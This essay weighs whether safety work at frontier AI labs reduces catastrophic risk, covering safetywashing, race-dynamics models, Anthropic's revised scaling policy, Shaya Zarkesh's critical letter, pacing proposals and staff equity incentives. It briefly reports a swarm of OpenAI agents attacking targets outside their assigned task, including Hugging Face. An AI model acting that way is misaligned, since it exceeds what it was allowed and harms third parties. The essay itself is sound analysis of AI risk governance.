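People who work at labs are sometimes inconsistent, saying that somebody else would do the lab's harmful work anyway but speaking of their safety work as though nobody else would do it. Both claims could be true of a researcher who is an ordinary engineer but unusually worried about catastrophe, but she has to show that they are true of her. The critic who always advises refusal wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job".

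Remmelt Ellen objects to treating the choice as an individual one. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, an essay from early 2024, and the discussion beneath it, he argues that if safety advocates publicly stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would realise that the work was harmful and that they might need to restrict it. He would rather see less talented people take the jobs. The calculation does leave out what a person's choice leads others to do, but that effect is hard to predict. One of Ellen's readers replied that the people who work at a company shape its shared beliefs, so if all the worried people stayed away, there would be even less concern for safety inside the labs. Todd, too, finds the idea of labs with no worried staff "pretty scary".

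### How safety research speeds up AI

Other safety research besides RLHF also helps to sell products. Customers, like safety researchers, want a model to behave predictably and tell the truth about what it has done. The revenue from a better product then helps pay for a larger successor. Someone who learns how a model works inside may see how to build a more efficient one. If a dangerous ability is also useful to customers, a test for it gives engineers a score to improve. Some plans for overseeing very capable AI depend on building AI that is as good as human researchers, which is itself a large advance in capabilities.

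Where safety research is done also matters. The critic who always advises refusing lab jobs says that if a lab makes a safety finding that can advance capabilities, it will use the finding to do so. Ellen adds that managers can reassign safety researchers to work they never signed up for. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who apply for jobs reducing catastrophic risk.

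The usual reply is that the benefits outweigh the harms. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but says people disagree strongly about which research does. Todd said much the same in 2026. Neither offers a measurement, so this premise depends on judgement more than the others do.

One anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours tried to estimate the harm done by adding one capabilities researcher to the field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by 1/6,000. If progress depended only on the number of researchers, a year's advances would arrive about an hour and a half sooner. The estimate is much too low for someone at a frontier lab, who has far more computing power than the average conference author and works on the most capable models.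 Even a small delay or acceleration would affect everyone on Earth. The adviser was defending jobs that advance capabilities as preparation for later safety work, and 80,000 Hours is wary of that reasoning because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

Another reply is that acceleration may not be so bad. If researchers slow down while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, a later breakthrough could use much more computing power, and AI might then advance too suddenly for anyone to adapt. This is known as a hardware overhang. Ellen asked why the stock would keep growing when the labs' own purchases were driving chip production. Her objection is strong when a lab makes the argument. 80,000 Hours itself says Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures seems to undermine OpenAI's use of the argument, though it thinks the general point could still hold.

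How much harm a job at a lab does depends heavily on the role. 80,000 Hours recommends some posts in safety research, governance and information security, but says that most jobs at a lab mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. It advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders and structure enough to "feel awesome" about its being a force for good. These jobs include sales, communications and work on larger models. Ellen complained that the organisation's job board nevertheless listed posts such as prompt engineer and IT support, without warning applicants about the risks. 80,000 Hours answered that a job outside safety can still be the best next step for some of its readers.

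The organisation isn't a neutral judge. It recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk, and discloses that he cofounded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He has since joined Anthropic. Still, the organisation's advice has become more cautious. In 2023 it said that many roles had high potential for reducing risk, and it now says that some do. In a 2026 page, *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells people already at the labs that their rare expertise and influence "may disappear soon". The page gives three examples of people who used theirs well, and two are former OpenAI employees who did so after leaving.

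Weighing the consequences won't settle the question for some people. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for refusing to do harmful work even if someone else would do it, and *Reasons for and against* says it is reasonable to feel bad about working for a company that builds AGI, whatever one's role. Carlsmith doesn't think this is a reason to stay away, but he thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway.

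### How to tell whether a safety team matters

A lab can also benefit from a safety team without using its findings. Safetywashing means presenting work or statements as safety efforts when they do little for safety. Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. A commenter on *Reasons for and against* doubted that research on extinction helps much with this, because most people find the subject strange and a company can buy goodwill more cheaply. Another replied that many skilled researchers whom labs want to hire worry about extinction. The researchers on such a team may be sincere, so whether a company is safetywashing has to be judged by how it treats their work.

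Computing power is the easiest thing to check, at least for insiders. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team. According to 80,000 Hours, several senior staff left in the spring of 2024 over a lack of support, reportedly including the company's failure to provide that computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in March 2026 that investment in safety jobs looked "like a rounding error" beside spending on more powerful systems. But a broken promise is better evidence than a small budget, because some safety research is cheap, and a small team that gets what it asks for may achieve more than a large one that doesn't.

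A safety team's influence over releases is harder to observe. A company might give the team a formal right to object and then overrule it every time, or the team might learn to object only when it expects to win. The most convincing evidence would be a release that the company delayed or changed, to its own disadvantage, because of something the team found, with records showing that managers had wanted to go ahead. A team that has never changed a release may only have worked on safe models, but that explanation doesn't hold if its members repeatedly raised serious problems and the launch date never moved.

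Freedom to publish varies even within a company. *Reasons for and against* says Anthropic's interpretability team generally doesn't discuss unpublished research or collaborate with outsiders, whereas Anthropic's alignment science team and Google DeepMind's interpretability team do both more widely. Secrecy can be justified, since some findings would help criminals or speed up a rival. It looks much worse if a lab publishes favorable results about its models and withholds unfavorable ones. Outsiders can't see what a lab has withheld, but they can at least look for papers in which its researchers report serious faults in a model the company still sells.

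## The argument that careful developers must stay ahead

A lab needs a stronger argument than its safety researchers do, because it has to show that its work on frontier AI makes the world safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made roughly the same argument. They say that someone will soon build powerful AI no matter who abstains, and that some developers are more careful than others. Since the leaders can set norms and influence rules for everyone else, they conclude that careful developers should lead.

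### The case in the labs' own words

Lab leaders who say that AI is coming anyway usually add that it should come. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wasn't "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

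Thinking a pause is infeasible is different from thinking it is undesirable, and someone who objects only that it is infeasible should welcome anything that makes one easier to arrange. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he wouldn't. If that is right, Amodei has reasons for building AI besides the belief that others would do it worse.

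The claim that developers differ in care is easier to accept. Few people would dispute Amodei's statement that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". But there is no agreed way to rank the labs by how careful they are.

OpenAI used the argument about influence in its Charter to justify staying at the cutting edge. Amodei calls Anthropic's version the "Race to the Top". The company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it is workable, and lets competition push other labs to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so.

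thezvi pointed out that some applicants may praise the practice because they want the job. He also noted that a lab can set an example from second place or joint first, as Amodei admits. The influence argument therefore supports staying near the front, but not necessarily ahead.

More than one lab has thought of itself as the careful developer. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Six years later, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start another lab. Both groups may have been sincere, but they can't both be running the most careful lab. OpenAI's Charter at least addressed this problem, with a promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. Without such a rule, every lab that considers itself careful can use the argument to justify going faster.

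### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) is the fullest criticism of this reasoning by someone who once accepted it. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. He published the letter on 26 November and updated it on 1 December.

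Zarkesh doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He thinks Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but he sees the problem as starting with that altruism. If employees believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and any precaution that slows it down begins to look like a risk to humanity. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

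This can happen even to people who reason carefully. Suppose a careful lab has a 40% chance of leading and a rival has a 60% chance. The careful lab's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's would carry 20%, so the overall risk is 16% (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20). A precaution would cut the careful lab's own risk to 9%, but the delay would lower its chance of leading from 40% to 35%. The overall risk would rise slightly, to 16.15%, so a conscientious employee might vote against the precaution on safety grounds.

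Now suppose the rivals are less dangerous than the employee thought, and their risk is really 15%. The overall risk is then 13% without the precaution and 12.9% with it, so the lab should take the precaution. Since the lab and the precaution are the same as before, the decision depended on the employee's opinion of other companies.

This is why Zarkesh thinks the argument gives Anthropic a reason to think poorly of its competitors. The more charitably Anthropic views them, especially Altman and OpenAI, the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration as a safety measure. He thinks individuals feel this pressure too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He found this unsettling himself as he watched other labs come to share many of Anthropic's fears. His biases were hard to see because his intelligent,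 well-meaning colleagues shared them. He says he didn't appreciate the extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left.

He offers the company's history as evidence. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He wasn't there for the early years, and Anthropic was already promising more capable systems in its 2021 funding announcement, so any initial doubt was short-lived. The later change is easier to believe. He also cites Anthropic's removal of a pledge to pause from its safety policy and its reversal of a plan to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what certain business customers do with its models. He blames competitive pressure for the reversal on data retention.

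Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation, and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. He counts several recent decisions as meaningful sacrifices that Anthropic made alone: it let outside evaluators work within the company, delayed its next frontier pretraining run, and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. A company that always put its lead first wouldn't have done these things.

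He still finds Anthropic's net impact hard to justify. He believes it sped up the race by pushing the frontier and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to pursue self-improving AI. He thinks it also helped China through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He is more worried by what he calls its dogmatic and hawkish attitude to competitors and to China, which he says has hampered cooperation. There is some outside support for his claim about speed. WPXI reported that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself, and its estimate doesn't measure how much Anthropic's presence sped up OpenAI or Google.

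Amodei defended Anthropic's record in an essay four days after the letter appeared. He said the company had made many mistakes, but had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi thinks this is true of some occasions but not others. Amodei's defense answers the suggestion that Anthropic never gives anything up for caution, but it doesn't address Zarkesh's harder point that people inside the company may be badly placed to notice when it should have done so and didn't.

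### The pledge to pause

The change to Anthropic's safety policy is a good test of that point because the company had written down in advance what it would do. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it couldn't meet the safety standards they required. Anthropic didn't mention first checking what competitors were doing.

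Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would publish its safety goals in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and assessments of its models' dangers in Risk Reports. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause on its own. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

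Anthropic gave the argument for careful leaders as its reason. It said that if one developer stopped while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also said that governments had been slow to act and had become more interested in competitiveness. On this view, a promise meant as an example for other developers made less sense once it was clear that they weren't following it.

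Zarkesh sees a safety policy giving way to competition, and the timing partly supports him. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. The promise was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, and the exception now covers those cases. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is similarly dismissive of Anthropic's June 2026 commitment to slow down if every rival did the same, which its author had called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

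Yet Anthropic has held back since the rewrite. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches noted. The later pretraining delay was also voluntary. These decisions make it hard to argue that Anthropic dropped the pledge so that it would never have to slow down. But it was free to decide otherwise, so a rival can't predict its behaviour from these decisions as reliably as from a rule.

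Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Zarkesh distrusts the judgement of the people who would make that decision, and they would be making it when they had the most to lose by stopping.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this situation, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety takes effort away from winning, so each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, so disaster is certain if the winner took no precautions and has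 a 30% chance if the winner's safety level is 0.7.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the stronger is ahead by a margin d. The weaker team can always overtake by cutting its own safety far enough. It will refrain only if it prefers the leader's safer victory to its own more dangerous one. At the equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice alone, the leader's safety is:

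s = d / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4 and reduces the chance of disaster to 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe with the same lead.

Extra teams can raise the risk of disaster because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the average chance of disaster from about 67% to 83%. Risk falls when differences in skill are large compared with what a team can gain by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about where teams stand generally increases the danger. A team that knows it is slightly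 behind knows exactly how much safety to sacrifice, but without that information it would be giving up safety for an uncertain advantage.

These percentages are not forecasts, but the model supports part of the labs' argument, since a developer with a long lead has time to be careful. Anthropic's revised policy follows the same logic by making an exception for when the company lacks a significant lead. But Amodei himself says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The model also gives reason to take Zarkesh's complaint about hostility seriously, because in the model contempt for a rival raises the risk even when both teams want to avoid disaster.

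However, the model assumes that all teams value safety equally, although they differ in capability. It therefore leaves out the premise that matters most to the labs, that one developer may be more conscientious than the rest, and can't show what happens in that case.

### When a careful lab makes the world safer

A rough calculation can include that difference. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the careful lab. If the lab joins, it leads 40% of the time, and its own AI carries a 10% risk. A rival leads the other 60% of the time, but the extra competition has made rivals hastier, raising their risk to 20% plus x percentage points.

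risk if the lab joins = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (20 + x) = 16 + 0.6x

This is lower than 20 only if x is below about 6.7. If competition from the careful lab raises the rivals' risk from 20% to 25%, the overall risk is 19%, so joining still helps. If it raises their risk to 30%, joining increases the overall risk to 22%, even though the careful lab's own risk is half of what its rivals' was before it arrived.

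The limit on x depends heavily on the lab's chance of leading and on how careful it remains once it is racing.

| Chance the careful lab leads | Risk from its own AI | Joining helps only if x is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 15 |
| 40% | 10% | 6.7 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 15% | 3.3 |
| 40% | 20% | 0 |

In the last row, the lab has become as careless as the companies it meant to improve on, so any added pressure does harm. The pressure from joining might also raise the careful lab's risk by the same number of points as its rivals', in which case the limit is 4.

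Anthropic's supporters can reply that x may be negative. If the Race to the Top works and other labs copy its precautions, rivals become safer than they would have been. With x at −3, the overall risk falls to 14.2%. Amodei's story about recruits describes pressure that would lower x, while Zarkesh's account of OpenAI and Google describes pressure that would raise it. Nobody has measured either effect, and a lab's staff will hear much more about rivals copying its practices than about rivals cutting corners.

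The calculation compares a world with the lab to one in which it never existed. That is the right comparison for judging whether Amodei and his colleagues should have founded Anthropic, but it is less useful now, because if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would keep what they had learned from competing with it and might not slow down. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to do good, provided it stops justifying itself by its competitors' faults, and he doesn't ask it to close.

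### Amodei, Altman and the problem of trust

In autumn 2026, the labs had a chance to find out whether they could trust one another. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for companies to improve their models more slowly while safety work caught up. Lab staff had called for ways to slow automated AI development two months earlier, and Coxon had resigned days before the essay appeared.

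According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments had persuaded him. AI had begun helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets outside their assigned task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In his post announcing the essay, which Secondo Piano News' *L'AI fa paura, freniamo* translated into Italian, he said recursive self-improvement needed extreme caution, or perhaps shouldn't be pursued at all.

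Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings that made it look bad. The second step would need an antitrust exemption from the US government before competitors could even discuss some of the limits. For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared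 it to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles and thought it was barely possible.

Infobae objected that Anthropic had volunteered to be watched but had made slowing down depend on others. This is accurate, but being watched makes slowing down easier. Teams in the race model can't make binding agreements, and real companies can't either unless each can check that the others are complying. Evaluators inside the labs could make that possible. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis were also supportive, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. By December, thezvi thought that the labs were admitting evaluators but showing them less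 than an employee would see, to protect intellectual property.

OpenAI then made a costlier gesture. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that frontier labs normally keep secret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he explained that the company tracks how well its models predict text that they haven't seen in training. The measure is the average loss per token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

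L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

A model has a low loss when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Perplexity is the loss with the logarithm undone, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. These small differences go with very large differences in ability.

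Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when models reach a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

He acknowledged that labs' perplexity figures are hard to compare because they use different data, that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that the metric misses improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. The last problem is serious, because a limit based on perplexity alone would have largely missed the arrival of reasoning models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi pointed out that the published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three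 years apart.

Zarkesh called the disclosure an olive branch, because OpenAI had shared closely guarded information without any assurance that others would do the same. He also suspected that OpenAI might think a perplexity limit would help it compete, and expected competitive interests to influence every lab's preferences. This is a particular difficulty for Anthropic, because any mechanism will be open to reasonable objections, and its staff may find it hard to tell whether they are raising them to protect safety or the company's position.

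One company did reciprocate. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft AI, backed the effort and gave a loss of 0.819 for his company's base model, measured on the same data. But Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and its model was well behind OpenAI's best, so it had less to lose than Anthropic or Google would. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did". If the race model's conclusion about information is correct, publishing such figures without an agreement could be harmful, because each lab would learn how close its rivals are.

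On 30 November both companies went further, within hours of each other. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admitted would recover some of the lost time. Six weeks is a small part of the year or two he had hoped for in September.

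Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in effect replied by describing the trust problem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they were making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. They said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

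Outsiders can't easily check either company's sacrifice. Tech Trenches observed that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. The blogger still believed that some delay had occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that third parties can't reproduce OpenAI's loss figures because they come from its internal code. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, citing a Washington Post report, said that both companies had also continued to release advanced models that autumn.

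The two proposals differ most over who would enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman want shared standards among developers, but Diario TI found nothing in their essay on where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Amodei called OpenAI's metric a step towards a common measure of capability, but he wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a dangerous model. He would also make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. There is no such law, but Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period, which exempts safety work.

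## Pay, equity and standing, and whether they bend judgement

Anthropic announced its six-week training delay eleven days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The people who decided on the delay owned some of those shares, as did almost everyone who had to carry it out. Zarkesh traced the company's blind spots mainly to altruism, but money and standing could distort a researcher's judgement just as subtly. Critics who raise this tend to conflate three claims: that money attracts people to the labs, that it keeps them there, and that it changes what they believe. Each needs its own evidence, because someone could take a job for the pay and still judge the danger accurately.

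### What the labs pay

US employers must declare a base salary when they seek an H-1B visa, a temporary work visa for foreigners with specialised skills. Business Insider collected Anthropic's declarations in June 2026, and Infobae repeated the ranges. Members of technical staff, a title that covers researchers and engineers, had base salaries from $133,952 to $1.38 million. Reinforcement learning researchers ranged from $112,778 to $500,000, and accountants from $141,378 to $230,000. These figures cover only jobs for which the company sought visas and leave out bonuses and shares.

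For anyone who joined early, the shares are worth far more than the salary. Anthropic has paid much of its equity as stock options, which give an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed exercise price. Options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, so those options were then worth an average of about $82.48 each before tax. The company also grants restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive once they meet certain conditions.

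Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its listing, discloses what staff hold as a group. On 30 June, option holders had paper gains of $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. By 30 September the gains had reached $119 billion, with $73 billion vested. Anthropic did not disclose how this wealth is divided among individuals, so every count of its new millionaires is an estimate.

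The estimates differ a good deal. In *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, Fore (2026) reported CNBC's estimate that the staff's combined stake was worth $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, including 2,800 with more than $10 million and 600 with more than $100 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. By Hill's estimate, more than half the staff have at least $10 million, but a few hundred early hires raise the $44 million average a lot. The research firm Sacra counts only about 2,800 millionaires among past and present employees. Much of the gap is probably because Sacra counted only vested equity and used a slightly lower share price. In *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell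 rival companies*, Fore (2026) wrote that the listing had minted "hundreds of multimillionaires", which is almost certainly too few.

Some staff had cash from their shares well before the listing. In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan to let employees sell shares privately. In the sale, completed in April, current and former employees and other selected shareholders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for $4.66 billion. When Anthropic listed, it let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and up to another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. Most newly listed companies make employees wait three to six months before selling any shares.

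The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Google DeepMind and Meta pay staff partly in shares of Alphabet and Meta, much larger companies whose share prices also depend on advertising, so their researchers' pay depends less on the success of any one model.

Meta set off a bidding war for researchers in the summer of 2025. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta disputed. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, refused a package that the Wall Street Journal put at up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta called the description inaccurate. Amodei said he would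 not make counter-offers to individuals, since it would be unfair to pay someone far more than an equally able colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg had picked that person.

### What it costs to leave

A vesting schedule sets when equity becomes an employee's to keep. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest over four years. If she leaves within the first year, she keeps none of them. After twelve months she owns a quarter of the grant, and the rest vests at about $83,000 a month.

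| She leaves after | She keeps | She gives up | She gives up if the shares have tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $4 million | $12 million |
| 12 months | $1 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| 18 months | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 36 months | $3 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| 48 months | $4 million | $0 | $0 |

In the last column, her contract is unchanged, but the company's success has tripled the value of her shares, so resigning after 18 months costs her $5 million more than it otherwise would have. Tripling is a plausible assumption, since Anthropic's shares went from $25.91 in the April sale to $83 in November. A block of unvested shares worth $2.5 million at the April price was worth about $8 million at the November price.

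A lab's valuation tends to climb when its models are improving quickly, which is also when an employee's objections about safety would matter most. Resigning in protest at such a time therefore carries the largest financial penalty.

The vested shares, however, make it easier to leave. After 18 months and a tripling in the share price, the researcher already owns $4.5 million, and another $7.5 million may matter less to her than the first million did. She would give up more by leaving than she once would have, but she can also afford it far better. Which effect is stronger depends on the person and on whether the company keeps giving her new grants with new vesting schedules.

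Across Anthropic, option gains totalled $119 billion on 30 September, of which $73 billion had vested and $46 billion had not. The unvested part came to nearly $9 million per employee, excluding restricted stock units. Again, individual amounts varied widely, but the average gives a rough idea of what staff would have forfeited by leaving that day.

According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI told staff in December 2025 that it was scrapping its minimum period before equity starts to vest, so that new employees would take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first shares. OpenAI evidently thinks that unvested equity affects how people behave at work.

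### Whether money attracts people

Axios first reported in early August 2026 that Amodei worried some newer recruits were coming for the money. Its story relied on a single unnamed source. Many others repeated the claim, including Infobae and Landymore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, a mocking headline that does not quote Amodei. The repetition adds no evidence, and Amodei may have put his concern more mildly than the source did.

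Landymore found the worry ironic, because Anthropic pays some of the best salaries in the industry and was preparing to list its shares. He has a point. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised a job managing calendars and expense claims for its leaders at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, and added that equity would be "a major component of the total compensation".

There are other signs that pay draws people. Some candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaching for interviews at AI companies, and the founder of one coaching firm told Bloomberg that this makes sense if a salary then rises by $200,000. Deitke refused one offer and took another twice as large. Pay probably explains later recruits' choices better than early ones', because people who joined Anthropic in 2021 could hope for a fortune but had little reason to expect one, while those who joined in 2026 could look up the company's valuation.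 The Anthropic staff who turned down Meta are only modest evidence against the influence of pay, because their own shares were rising fast.

A refusal shows only that a person rejected one offer at one moment. Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025, two months after the report that he had turned it down. He may have joined for reasons unrelated to money, and the terms he accepted are not public.

Anthropic tries to screen job candidates for motive. Each one has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others recalled a more general question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers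 work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script. Two former employees said the question was not always part of the process, although posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing employers, suggest interviewers were asking it in 2025.

Candidates can easily guess the approved answer to such a question. Someone who cares only about money has good reason to say that losing it would be fine, since the job might be worth millions. One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly, saying they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero and would rather combine doing good with building a lasting business. The interviewer didn't seem to like this. If that account is accurate, candidates can do worse on the question by being candid, although a safety-minded company presumably wants candour.

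A made-up example shows how much coaching matters. Suppose that of every 100 candidates, 30 come mainly for the money and 70 for the mission, and that 95% of the mission-minded give an acceptable answer. If only 40% of the money-minded do, 12 of them pass along with about 67 of the others, and the money-minded fall from 30% of candidates to 15% of those who pass. But if coaching and common sense raise their success rate to 80%, 24 pass and they still make up about 26%, so the question barely changes who joins.

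The question can still be useful. A candidate who has never thought about the conflict between safety and profit will probably show it, and someone who finds the question absurd may withdraw. By asking it, the company also tells recruits that it might one day sacrifice their wealth, and employees can remind it of this later. But the question can't predict how a person will judge evidence after four years of rising share prices, because a candidate who is sincere in the interview may change.

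In the same interview, candidates describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. Their answers are somewhat better evidence because they concern past behaviour, although an interviewer usually can't check them. Mills also reported that Anthropic doesn't let candidates negotiate pay. This removes one reward for greed, but a fixed offer of valuable shares still attracts greedy people.

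### Whether money keeps people

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* included estimates of employees' wealth and quoted Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, as saying that Anthropic had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. Benson is well placed to observe the market in private shares, but he can't know employees' motives, and people also stay in jobs they like.

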